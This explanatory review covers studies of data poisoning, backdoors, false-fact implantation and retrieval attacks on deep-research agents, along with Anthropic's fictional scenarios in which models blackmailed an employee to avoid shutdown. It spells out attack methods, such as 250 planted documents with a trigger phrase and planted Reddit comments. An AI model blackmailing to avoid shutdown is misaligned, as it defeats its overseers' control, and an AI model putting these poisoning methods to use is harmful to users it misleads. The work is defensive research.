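In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

In May 2026, the company said this behaviour came from training its models on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also attributes the behaviour to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that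 when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

Three results supported this view. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, improved the models' behaviour, so that stage was unlikely to be the cause. Training a model on new documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

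There is fairly good evidence that pretraining matters, but only weak evidence that science fiction in particular is to blame. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories, and they did not retrain it without them. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the problem. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked even better, cutting the average rate of bad behaviour in three similar tests from 22% to about 1%. Futurism was sceptical for another reason, portraying the explanation as an AI company blaming the rest of humanity for its product's faults.

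### Forums, fiction and news

Anthropic's explanation points to fiction, and there is far more fiction and news about AI than alignment writing. The keyword filter in the Tice study removed 46.5 billion tokens from the pretraining text. All the posts in Harley-ml's dataset would equal only 0.2% of that. The filter was deliberately broad, and much of what it removed was general writing about science, software, biology or military matters, such as a news report about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. The researchers removed fiction, news, technical articles and forum posts together, so the 14-point improvement from filtering is weak evidence about LessWrong.

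Specialist writing could still matter more than its share of the text suggests. A film may teach a model that AI resists being shut down, but is unlikely to explain how an AI could behave well during tests to avoid retraining. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes some evidence of this influence from a paper in which Anthropic researchers found that text from earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour in some of their tests. Those earlier papers are specialist research, but not forum posts.

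A direct test would be to train one model on a corpus with only LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and their mirrors removed, and another on the same corpus with only fiction removed. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so a test at that scale would be affordable.

### Whether to filter out alignment writing

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the experiment by Hu and colleagues that publishing a description of how AI might go wrong could make that outcome more likely. Others doubt that authors could make much difference by staying silent, given the trillions of other tokens in a training corpus.

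Another reason to keep some of this writing away from models is that it explains how researchers test and monitor AI, which could help a misaligned model avoid detection. Tice and colleagues found filtering less effective than adding good examples, but they think filtering out detailed discussions of how to monitor a model's reasoning may still be worthwhile.

If most of the detailed writing really is on a few sites, a developer could remove most of it by excluding those sites, losing perhaps a few hundredths of a percent of the corpus, whereas the keyword filter in the Tice study flagged 9.3%. Some LessWrong members want the site to let authors exclude individual posts from training. The site could ask crawlers to skip those posts, require visitors to log in, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the posts in their training data and delete them. Some crawlers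 ignore such requests, and copies or summaries on other websites would remain.

The main drawback of removing this writing from training data is that a model that has never read about deceptive AI may be worse at detecting it, and researchers increasingly use AI to help with safety work. Developers could restore some of this knowledge in post-training or let the model look it up. A misaligned model with web access could look it up too, but developers could at least see which pages it had read and block some of them.

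Filtering might also make behaviour worse in unexpected ways. One reader of the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that it would make models better aligned overall but cause some new problems, because a model might misunderstand what its own actions imply. In the Anthropic paper quoted in the weblog post, a model that began to hack its rewards also started to misbehave in other ways. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from pretraining that reward hacking and other bad behaviour go together. Adding one line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, so the model's beliefs about what cheating meant seem to have mattered as much as the cheating itself.

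### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues favour leaving the alignment writing in and adding more text about AI behaving well. Their documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it, so the model still learns about the danger. Filtering added little once these documents were in the training text. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad option 12.4% of the time without filtering and 10.6% with it.

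A developer can easily produce enough text to outweigh a niche community's, provided that the new documents address the same situations. The synthetic documents about good behaviour came to about 5.5 billion tokens, 57 times as many as in Harley-ml's collection of LessWrong posts. For the models trained on them only at the end, 500 million tokens were enough.

What kind of text works best is less clear. Tice and colleagues had poor results with 5,219 stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and loyal AI companion. The stories contained 881 million tokens but helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour with only 14 million tokens of stories, but their models were more capable and their stories followed written principles for how Claude should behave. The Tice study's successful documents also closely resembled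 its test questions, which may explain much of their advantage over the stories.

Adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's training text doesn't protect the model from every kind of later training. The improvement lasted when Tice and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary coding and multiple-choice questions. But further training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports made all the models, including the one trained on the good examples, give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The added documents also lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

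Geodesic Research, the non-profit that led the study, wrote in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that leading AI companies now use these methods. It also thinks the most serious misalignment may come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, not from the text a model was trained on. It aims to give models good tendencies that will persist through reinforcement learning.

Other researchers are trying to connect the good examples more closely to the model's own character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of pretraining documents, and argues that values learned from the start may last longer than those added at the end. In the Tice study, however, starting early made only a small difference after post-training, with a rate of 12.4% compared with 14.4% for the model that read the documents at the end.

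Edward James Young describes an experiment that kept accounts of bad behaviour in the training data but limited when they applied. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a unique token, but behave well otherwise. The model learned to make that distinction. If the method proves reliable, a developer could keep the knowledge in alignment writing without teaching the model to expect itself to behave badly.

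## Documents planted in pretraining data

Developers and safety researchers can add billions of tokens to a model's training text. Outsiders can't, but they can publish web pages, edit wikis or post on forums, and a crawler may collect the result. Data poisoning means adding text to training data, or to the pages a model looks up, to change what the model says. A few hundred extra posts about a niche subject might change a model's answers, depending on how many documents an attack needs and whether that number grows with the amount of genuine text.

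### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier research usually gave the size of such an attack as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of planted text, far more than most attackers could get into it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, however large the corpus.

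The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice the standard amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

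A planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for text a model can predict well and very high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

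The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models were just as vulnerable as the smallest, even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. This is likely because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

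Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, mixing planted examples into its data. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely caused the switch. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

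The researchers also tested this idea in post-training by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a request ended with a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

The researchers did not turn their pretrained models into assistants, so it is unknown whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Each backdoor paired a fixed phrase with a simple response, and a more complicated behaviour might need more planted documents. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards.

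### False medical claims

Unlike a made-up trigger phrase, which appears nowhere else in the corpus, a false medical claim has to compete with a great deal of accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in a widely used training dataset and trained models on it. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, which would be a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

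False statements could do the same harm without an attacker. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the research, points out in an NYU Langone article that language models rely heavily on unverified text.

The researchers also built a program that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The program caught over 90% of the misinformation, according to a summary of the study, *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, but few niche subjects have a comparable database.

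### How many comments would reach a corpus

In both studies, the researchers put the planted text directly into the training data. Most of what an outsider posts on the web would never reach it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds that a comment under a web page, such as a blog post, will end up in training data.

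They searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot for comment sections and replaced the comments in saved copies with planted ones, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the copies through the open filtering tools behind a corpus called Dolma 3. The table shows the share that passed each stage, out of those that passed the previous one.

| Stage | Share that passed |
|---|---:|
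| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is in the text extracted from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the last three shares gives 5.5%, the chance of surviving all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore

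0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 planted pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section, so the number of comments actually posted would be much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

The estimate could still overstate what an attacker could achieve. A saved page doesn't show whether the site has moderators or a spam filter, and another company's pipeline might discard more comments. But the planted comments passed the filters almost as often as real ones, which passed 7.2% of the time. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, did not work at all because their content loads separately and the crawler's copy of the page doesn't include it.

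Reaching 250 pages may not be enough either. The documents in the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. With one comment per page, 250 pages would contain about 12,500 planted tokens, only 3% of the amount in that experiment. The form of the text also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

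For a niche subject, how the filters treat one particular forum matters more than the average over random pages. If they accept most of the forum's threads, a new post there has a much higher chance of being included than 0.13%.

### What planted comments did to brand preferences

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments would change a model. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. One claimed that Citroën was the better brand for rough rural roads. They mixed these texts into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, where the texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens.

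The test used new comparisons and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the promoted brand. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
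| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the largest model's preference for the promoted brand rose 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples reduced the increase to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, depending on the dose. The smallest model kept more of the effect. If larger models continued to keep less, ordinary post-training would leave very little of the effect in a large commercial model, but nobody has tested one. Some of the preference may also have remained hidden, as in the reward hacking experiments, where later training brought back behaviour that post-training had almost eliminated.

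These doses were very large. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% was 52 million tokens, or about a million comments of 50 tokens each. Even the lowest dose would take about 10,000 such comments. All of the planted text came from 40 short passages for each pair of brands, so each passage must have appeared many times in the training data.

### Why estimates for false facts differ

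*Believe It or Not* measured how many documents it takes to make a model accept a false fact, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, which was already an assistant, on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents about one false fact. The model typically began to accept the fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Obviously false claims needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. Adding the names of respected people and institutions made no difference.

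*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that gains levelled off at a much smaller number, about 100 documents per fact, when the goal was to make Qwen3-8B accept any statement placed in a special part of its prompt. The researchers trained the model on documents about 40 false facts and tested it on 80 different ones. The original model accepted the new facts 30% of the time. This rose to 44% with one training document per fact, 56% with 100 and 57% with 500. The training taught a general habit of accepting what the prompt said. To make a model accept one particular fact without any prompt, the researchers used 10,000 documents.

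The result can also depend on how researchers test the model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each chosen country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The researchers then had the models play a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with models trained on false statements than with models trained on true ones. A model could therefore fail almost every direct question and still lead the program to the right capital most of the time.

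False training could also affect a model's choices when it still answered a direct question correctly. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

| Study | Planted text | Stage of training | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
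| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Pretraining | Higher probability for one brand |
| Tian and Rizoiu | 1,000 statements per fact | Further training of a finished model | Preference for a false capital, and choices in a game |
| *Believe It or Not* | 2,000 to 10,000 documents per fact | Fine-tuning | Answers that agree with the false fact |
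| Sutradhar and Roger | About 100 documents for each of 40 facts | Fine-tuning | Acceptance of other false facts in the prompt |

Much of the difference between 250 documents and several thousand probably comes from what the model has already learned. A new trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, which all pair it with the same response. By contrast, a model trained on thousands of recipes will already tend to predict 350°F for a cake. The stage of training matters too, because planted text in fine-tuning is concentrated and comes last, which should make it more effective than the same text scattered through pretraining. Fine-tuning results may therefore underestimate how many documents an attacker would need on the open web.

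Real misinformation also tends to mix numbers with a story, and a model can learn one without the other. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. When they asked it for accounts of the fires, 15 of 36 answers mentioned arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The false story often appeared without the inflated number, so a test that looked only for "183" would have missed many of these answers.

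### Whether niche subjects are easier to poison

A model may be easier to mislead about an obscure subject, because fewer accurate documents contradict the planted ones. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) altered individual facts in training data and found 54.6% more inaccuracy on long-tail knowledge than on dominant topics. But when several attacks took place at once, they found that the extra damage was greatest for dominant topics.

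*Believe It or Not* gives some indirect support. The probability the model assigned to a false statement before training was a good predictor of whether training would make the model accept it, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. One group of false facts concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so no training text contradicted them. After a smaller model had learned these facts, the researchers could not find a pattern in its internal activity that separated them from true statements, though they could for most of the claims that contradicted established science or history. An obscure product may be similar to a recent event in this respect, since the model has read little about either.

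Other results point the opposite way. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models further on true and false versions of 52 facts. The models shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised or time-specific ones, even with equal exposure. But all 52 facts were fairly standard, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold, and none was as obscure as a subject with one forum.

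Yi, Lever and colleagues, in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, found that knowledge editing, a way to change a particular fact stored in a model, worked less well on rare biomedical facts than on common ones. This is weaker evidence about planted documents, because most editing methods don't train the model on a corpus containing conflicting true and false claims.

In a loosely comparable study of image classifiers, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked images that clean models had classified either reliably or unreliably during training. For pictures of planes, the attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on images classified unreliably and 47.28% of the time on those classified reliably. The pattern did not hold consistently on a second dataset, which had only 500 training examples per category, so it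 may be a poor guide to subjects with very little training data.

The results may be mixed because a planted claim about an obscure subject is itself a rare fact. The model may have seen little text that contradicts the claim, but it may also fail to learn the claim or to recall it when asked. Genuine experts on the subject have the same difficulty getting a model to learn and recall what they write, although a determined attacker could write more.

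It also matters how planted text reaches the model. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the available text in a small language, though they did not test this. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that attacks through retrieval rarely reached the model on niche product topics, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly in searches.

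### Fifty planted documents among 500 or 500,000

Suppose someone plants 50 documents about each of two products, all making the same false claim. If the first product has 500 genuine documents about it and the second has 500,000, the planted ones make up 9.1% of the total for the first and 0.01% for the second. If exposure depends on that share, the first product is about 900 times as exposed as the second. If it depends only on the number of planted documents, the two are equally exposed.

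With a trigger phrase, the number of planted documents seems to be what matters. Fifty would probably be too few in either case, since even 100 failed in the gibberish experiment. Souly and colleagues also found that varying the amount of clean text made little difference for models of the same size. But the extra text never mentioned the trigger, so it could not contradict the planted documents. More genuine documents about a product might contradict planted ones.

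Churina and colleagues came closest to directly testing how the share of false text affects a model's answers. They further trained models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on text that stated each fact either correctly or falsely. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

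By that measure, 50 planted documents among 500 would have little effect. To make up half the total, an attacker would need 500 planted documents for the first product and 500,000 for the second. However, training length was fixed, so raising the share of false statements also raised their number, and the experiment can't show which of the two caused the change. The models had also learned the true facts in their original pretraining, so the share of false statements across all their training was lower than the stated one.

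The brand experiment by Graf and colleagues allows a rough comparison between models trained on nearly the same number of planted tokens. At a dose of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference for the promoted brand rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The effect was no smaller in the larger model, even though it was trained on 11 times as much other text, presumably including about 11 times as much about the brands. With ten times as much planted text, preference rose by 18.6 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger.

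This suggests that genuine text protects less than its share of the data would imply, at least before fine-tuning. But the models also differed in size, and a larger model may learn enough from each planted example to cancel out the dilution. Ordinary articles about Boeing and Airbus also seldom say that one is better, so they may not contradict the planted opinions as clearly as a manual contradicts a wrong torque setting.

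No published experiment seems to vary only the number of genuine documents on a subject while keeping the model and the planted documents the same. Researchers could do this with a method similar to the trivia experiment's. They could take a subject with 500,000 documents, delete all but 500 from one copy of the corpus, and plant the same documents in both copies. A good test would use several hundred planted documents, because 50 might have no effect in either copy.

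Planted documents also have an advantage over ordinary mistakes because they can all repeat the same error. Twenty people who misremember a torque setting may give 20 different figures, but 20 planted posts can give the same one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested the effect of such consistency on models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, trained from scratch on correct and incorrect answers to math problems. When the errors followed a rule that larger models could learn, the share of probability on the correct answer fell from five points above a neutral baseline to seven below it. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule produced. Counting true and false documents alone would not show whether the errors were scattered or consistent.

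### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean text can even make an attack work better, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found for fine-tuning in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael.

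They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training on the 5,000 planted lists alone did not have this effect. Training on 20 times as many planted lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

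Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to use German is the sum of *a*, the effect of the number-continuation task, and *b*, the effect of the name Michael. Every planted example includes both, so the examples show only that *a* + *b* is high. Training on them alone tends to attribute the tendency to the task, which leaves *b* small, so the model answers an ordinary question from Michael in English. The clean examples include the task without the name and show no tendency to use German. They push *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for nearly all of the tendency in the planted examples.

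The effect also occurred with human-written text. The researchers paired the name Michael with 600 examples of outdated bird names from a book published in 1838. A model trained on these alone answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that paired other users' names with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the planted ones in task and format. Adding unrelated text weakened the effect, and removing the name Michael from the planted number lists eliminated it. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that further training on clean web text weakened a backdoor, since most of that text was unrelated to the planted examples.

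On a real forum, an obscure product name could play the same role as Michael. Suppose a hundred planted posts praise one little-known supplement, while thousands of ordinary posts in the same style discuss other supplements more critically. The ordinary posts might teach the model to associate the praise with that product rather than with supplements in general. Nobody has tested whether this happens in pretraining, where the model is also trained on a vast amount of unrelated text. If it does, a developer who trained a small test model on only the suspicious posts could find no effect and wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

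## Supplement advice drawn from a few Reddit communities

Text planted in training data can affect a chatbot's answers only after a developer trains a new model on it, while a page that the chatbot looks up can affect them as soon as a search engine lists it. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community that discusses supplements, experimental drugs and longevity, accused companies of using their forum in this second way.

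The moderators restricted new discussion of hormone replacement therapy and peptides to weekly threads. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. The ones people discuss there range from GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss, to less regulated injections that companies sell for muscle growth, recovery or anti-ageing.

### What the moderators reported

According to Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), published by the news site 404 Media, the moderators wrote that companies were using the subreddit for answer engine optimisation (AEO), which means writing material so that chatbots will repeat it. They also complained about a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use on the forum.

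PPC Land (2026) attributes the ban to the companies' campaign rather than the subject matter, but the subject clearly mattered too. TechSpot quotes a moderator who worried about physical harm and described risky suppliers and posts from teenagers. The moderator said promotional posts often begin as broad questions that people like to argue about, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Brand names then appear as if by chance. Some of the accounts have long, ordinary posting histories, and some belong to real people whom companies pay. Moderators rely mostly on experience to spot them, and worry about punishing honest members by mistake.

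This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots. But nobody has published a count of the planted posts, and nobody seems to have shown that one changed a chatbot's answer about a peptide. The moderators can't see which posts ChatGPT or Gemini looks up.

### How often the same pages come up

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, three researchers at Cornell Tech measured how such posts could reach deep-research agents. These AI systems break a question into several web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini.

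User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of the user-generated pages were on Reddit. The researchers then counted how many of these user-generated pages came up for at least two questions on the same topic.

| Topic | Questions | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancelling Comcast Xfinity | 33 | 20 | 48 | 8 |
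| Cancelling Amazon Prime | 22 | 10 | 36 | 3 |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 11 | 7 | 24 | 5 |
| Comparing two vacuum cleaners | 11 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Mexican restaurants near Austin | 11 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Brunch in Detroit | 11 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Roadside assistance in Minneapolis | 11 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Antivirus software | 11 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Supplements for building muscle | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
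| Supplements for weight loss | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

OmniThink retrieved the same video for all 11 questions about vacuum cleaners. Some repetition was to be expected, because each set of 11 was one question and ten rephrasings of it. Real users would ask more varied questions. The researchers also picked topics where community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the figures don't describe web searches in general.

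In another respect, the figures are too low because the researchers counted only pages from eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. They left out independent forums and the customer forum on Xfinity's own website, which several of their example reports cite. If nearly everything about a subject were on one enthusiasts' forum, this method would find almost no user-generated content.

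### A planted sentence in a search result

The researchers then simulated an attack with software that altered search results before they reached the agent, without posting anything on real websites. For each topic, the software added a sentence of about 13 words promoting something fictional to a user-generated page that came up often. In one run, a report on Mexican food near Austin listed an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, alongside real ones and cited a Reddit thread as the source.

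| System | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the fictional item, when the page reached the agent | Report named the fictional item, all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column, which covers only runs where the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the fictional item. Co-STORM was the easiest to influence once it had the page, because it adds every search extract to its notes. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which removed some of the planted text.

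Surrounding the planted text with genuine comments did not weaken its effect much. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with about 130 planted words. The planted words made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved, but when an altered thread reached the agent, 30% to 53% of reports named the fictional item.

When the altered page reached the agent, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance company, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown currencies. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it can't show whether the much stronger models in current products would be harder to fool.

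### Why two tests on supplements disagree

In this main test, the attack failed on supplements, probably because health authorities and other established websites filled the search results. For questions about weight loss, the altered page reached none of the agents. For questions about building muscle, it reached only OmniThink, and none of the reports cited the page or named the fictional product.

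After learning about r/Biohackers, the researchers ran a second supplements test with 460 questions. They based the questions on posts by people deciding whether to take something, drawn from subreddits such as r/Supplements, r/Peptides and r/biohacking. They kept only substances with little or no authoritative evidence of effectiveness. The simulated attacker tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist.

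The planted text reached the agent for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and the agent cited it for 97 of them. The agent named the fake compound in 46 reports (10% of the total).

The type of question probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. Thousands of publishers have an article on the best supplements for weight loss, so a forum thread competes with them in the search results. Hardly anyone except forum members writes about taking a particular unapproved peptide. A few threads can therefore strongly influence the answers to obscure questions, even within a broad subject where they otherwise have little influence.

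However, the second test can't show how often this would happen with supplement questions in general. All the questions came from Reddit posts, which makes a search more likely to lead back to Reddit. The researchers also used only Co-STORM, the system that had been easiest to influence, and they counted any report that named the compound, even without clear advice. In their published example, the report mentions that some people had switched to the fake compound for better energy and recovery. A reader could easily take that as a recommendation, but it is weaker than the agent telling them to buy it.

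The untampered version of the same report has a different weakness in that it relies on 42 Drugs.com reviews, whose writers are as self-selected as the members of a supplement forum. It uses these reviews to give a substance an average rating of 7.3 out of 10 and to state that 64% of users, or about 27 people, had a positive experience.

The researchers write that the subreddit changed its rules after publicity about an early draft of their study. This is doubtful, because 404 Media reported the ban on 3 June and did not publish its article about the research until 15 June.

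### Gemini and OpenAI's citations

The researchers could not simulate the attack on commercial products, because the companies run the searches on their own servers. Instead, they asked the products the same 176 questions and examined the citations. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, or 12.1%, but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748, or 0.4%. Gemini cited one video about cancelling Xfinity in its answers to 19 different questions.

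OpenAI's agent cited about four pages per report, compared with Gemini's 29, but this doesn't explain the gap in how many user-generated pages they cited. If user-generated pages had made up the same share of its citations as they did of Gemini's, OpenAI's agent would have cited about 90 of them.

OpenAI's agent could read a Reddit thread without citing it, so a low citation rate does not prove that it ignores Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* provides some evidence of this from ordinary ChatGPT searches. It describes an analysis of 1.4 million prompts by the marketing software company Ahrefs. ChatGPT cited about half of all the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit source. It is unknown whether the uncited threads affected the answers, and readers could not tell from the citations if they did.

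### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. The Cornell Tech researchers blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM, which stopped the attack by removing the pages it depended on. The agent did not search for replacements, so it averaged 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5. The reports' average score from an automatic grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

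These losses are small, although the study's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports. The researchers argue that the grader's scores depend mostly on good writing and would not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, but it means the experiment did not measure the main harm of blocking. They also tested blocking only on the original 176 questions, where about five in six of the retrieved pages came from elsewhere. For an obscure peptide, blocking Reddit might leave the agent with very little, and it would not block independent forums.

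A language model could also check each page for signs of manipulation. Checking only the user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not report how many planted sentences such a check would catch.

They tested filters that look for unnatural text, which can catch the garbled passages that some automated attacks produce. But the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that removed the least fluent text would mostly have discarded what real people wrote.

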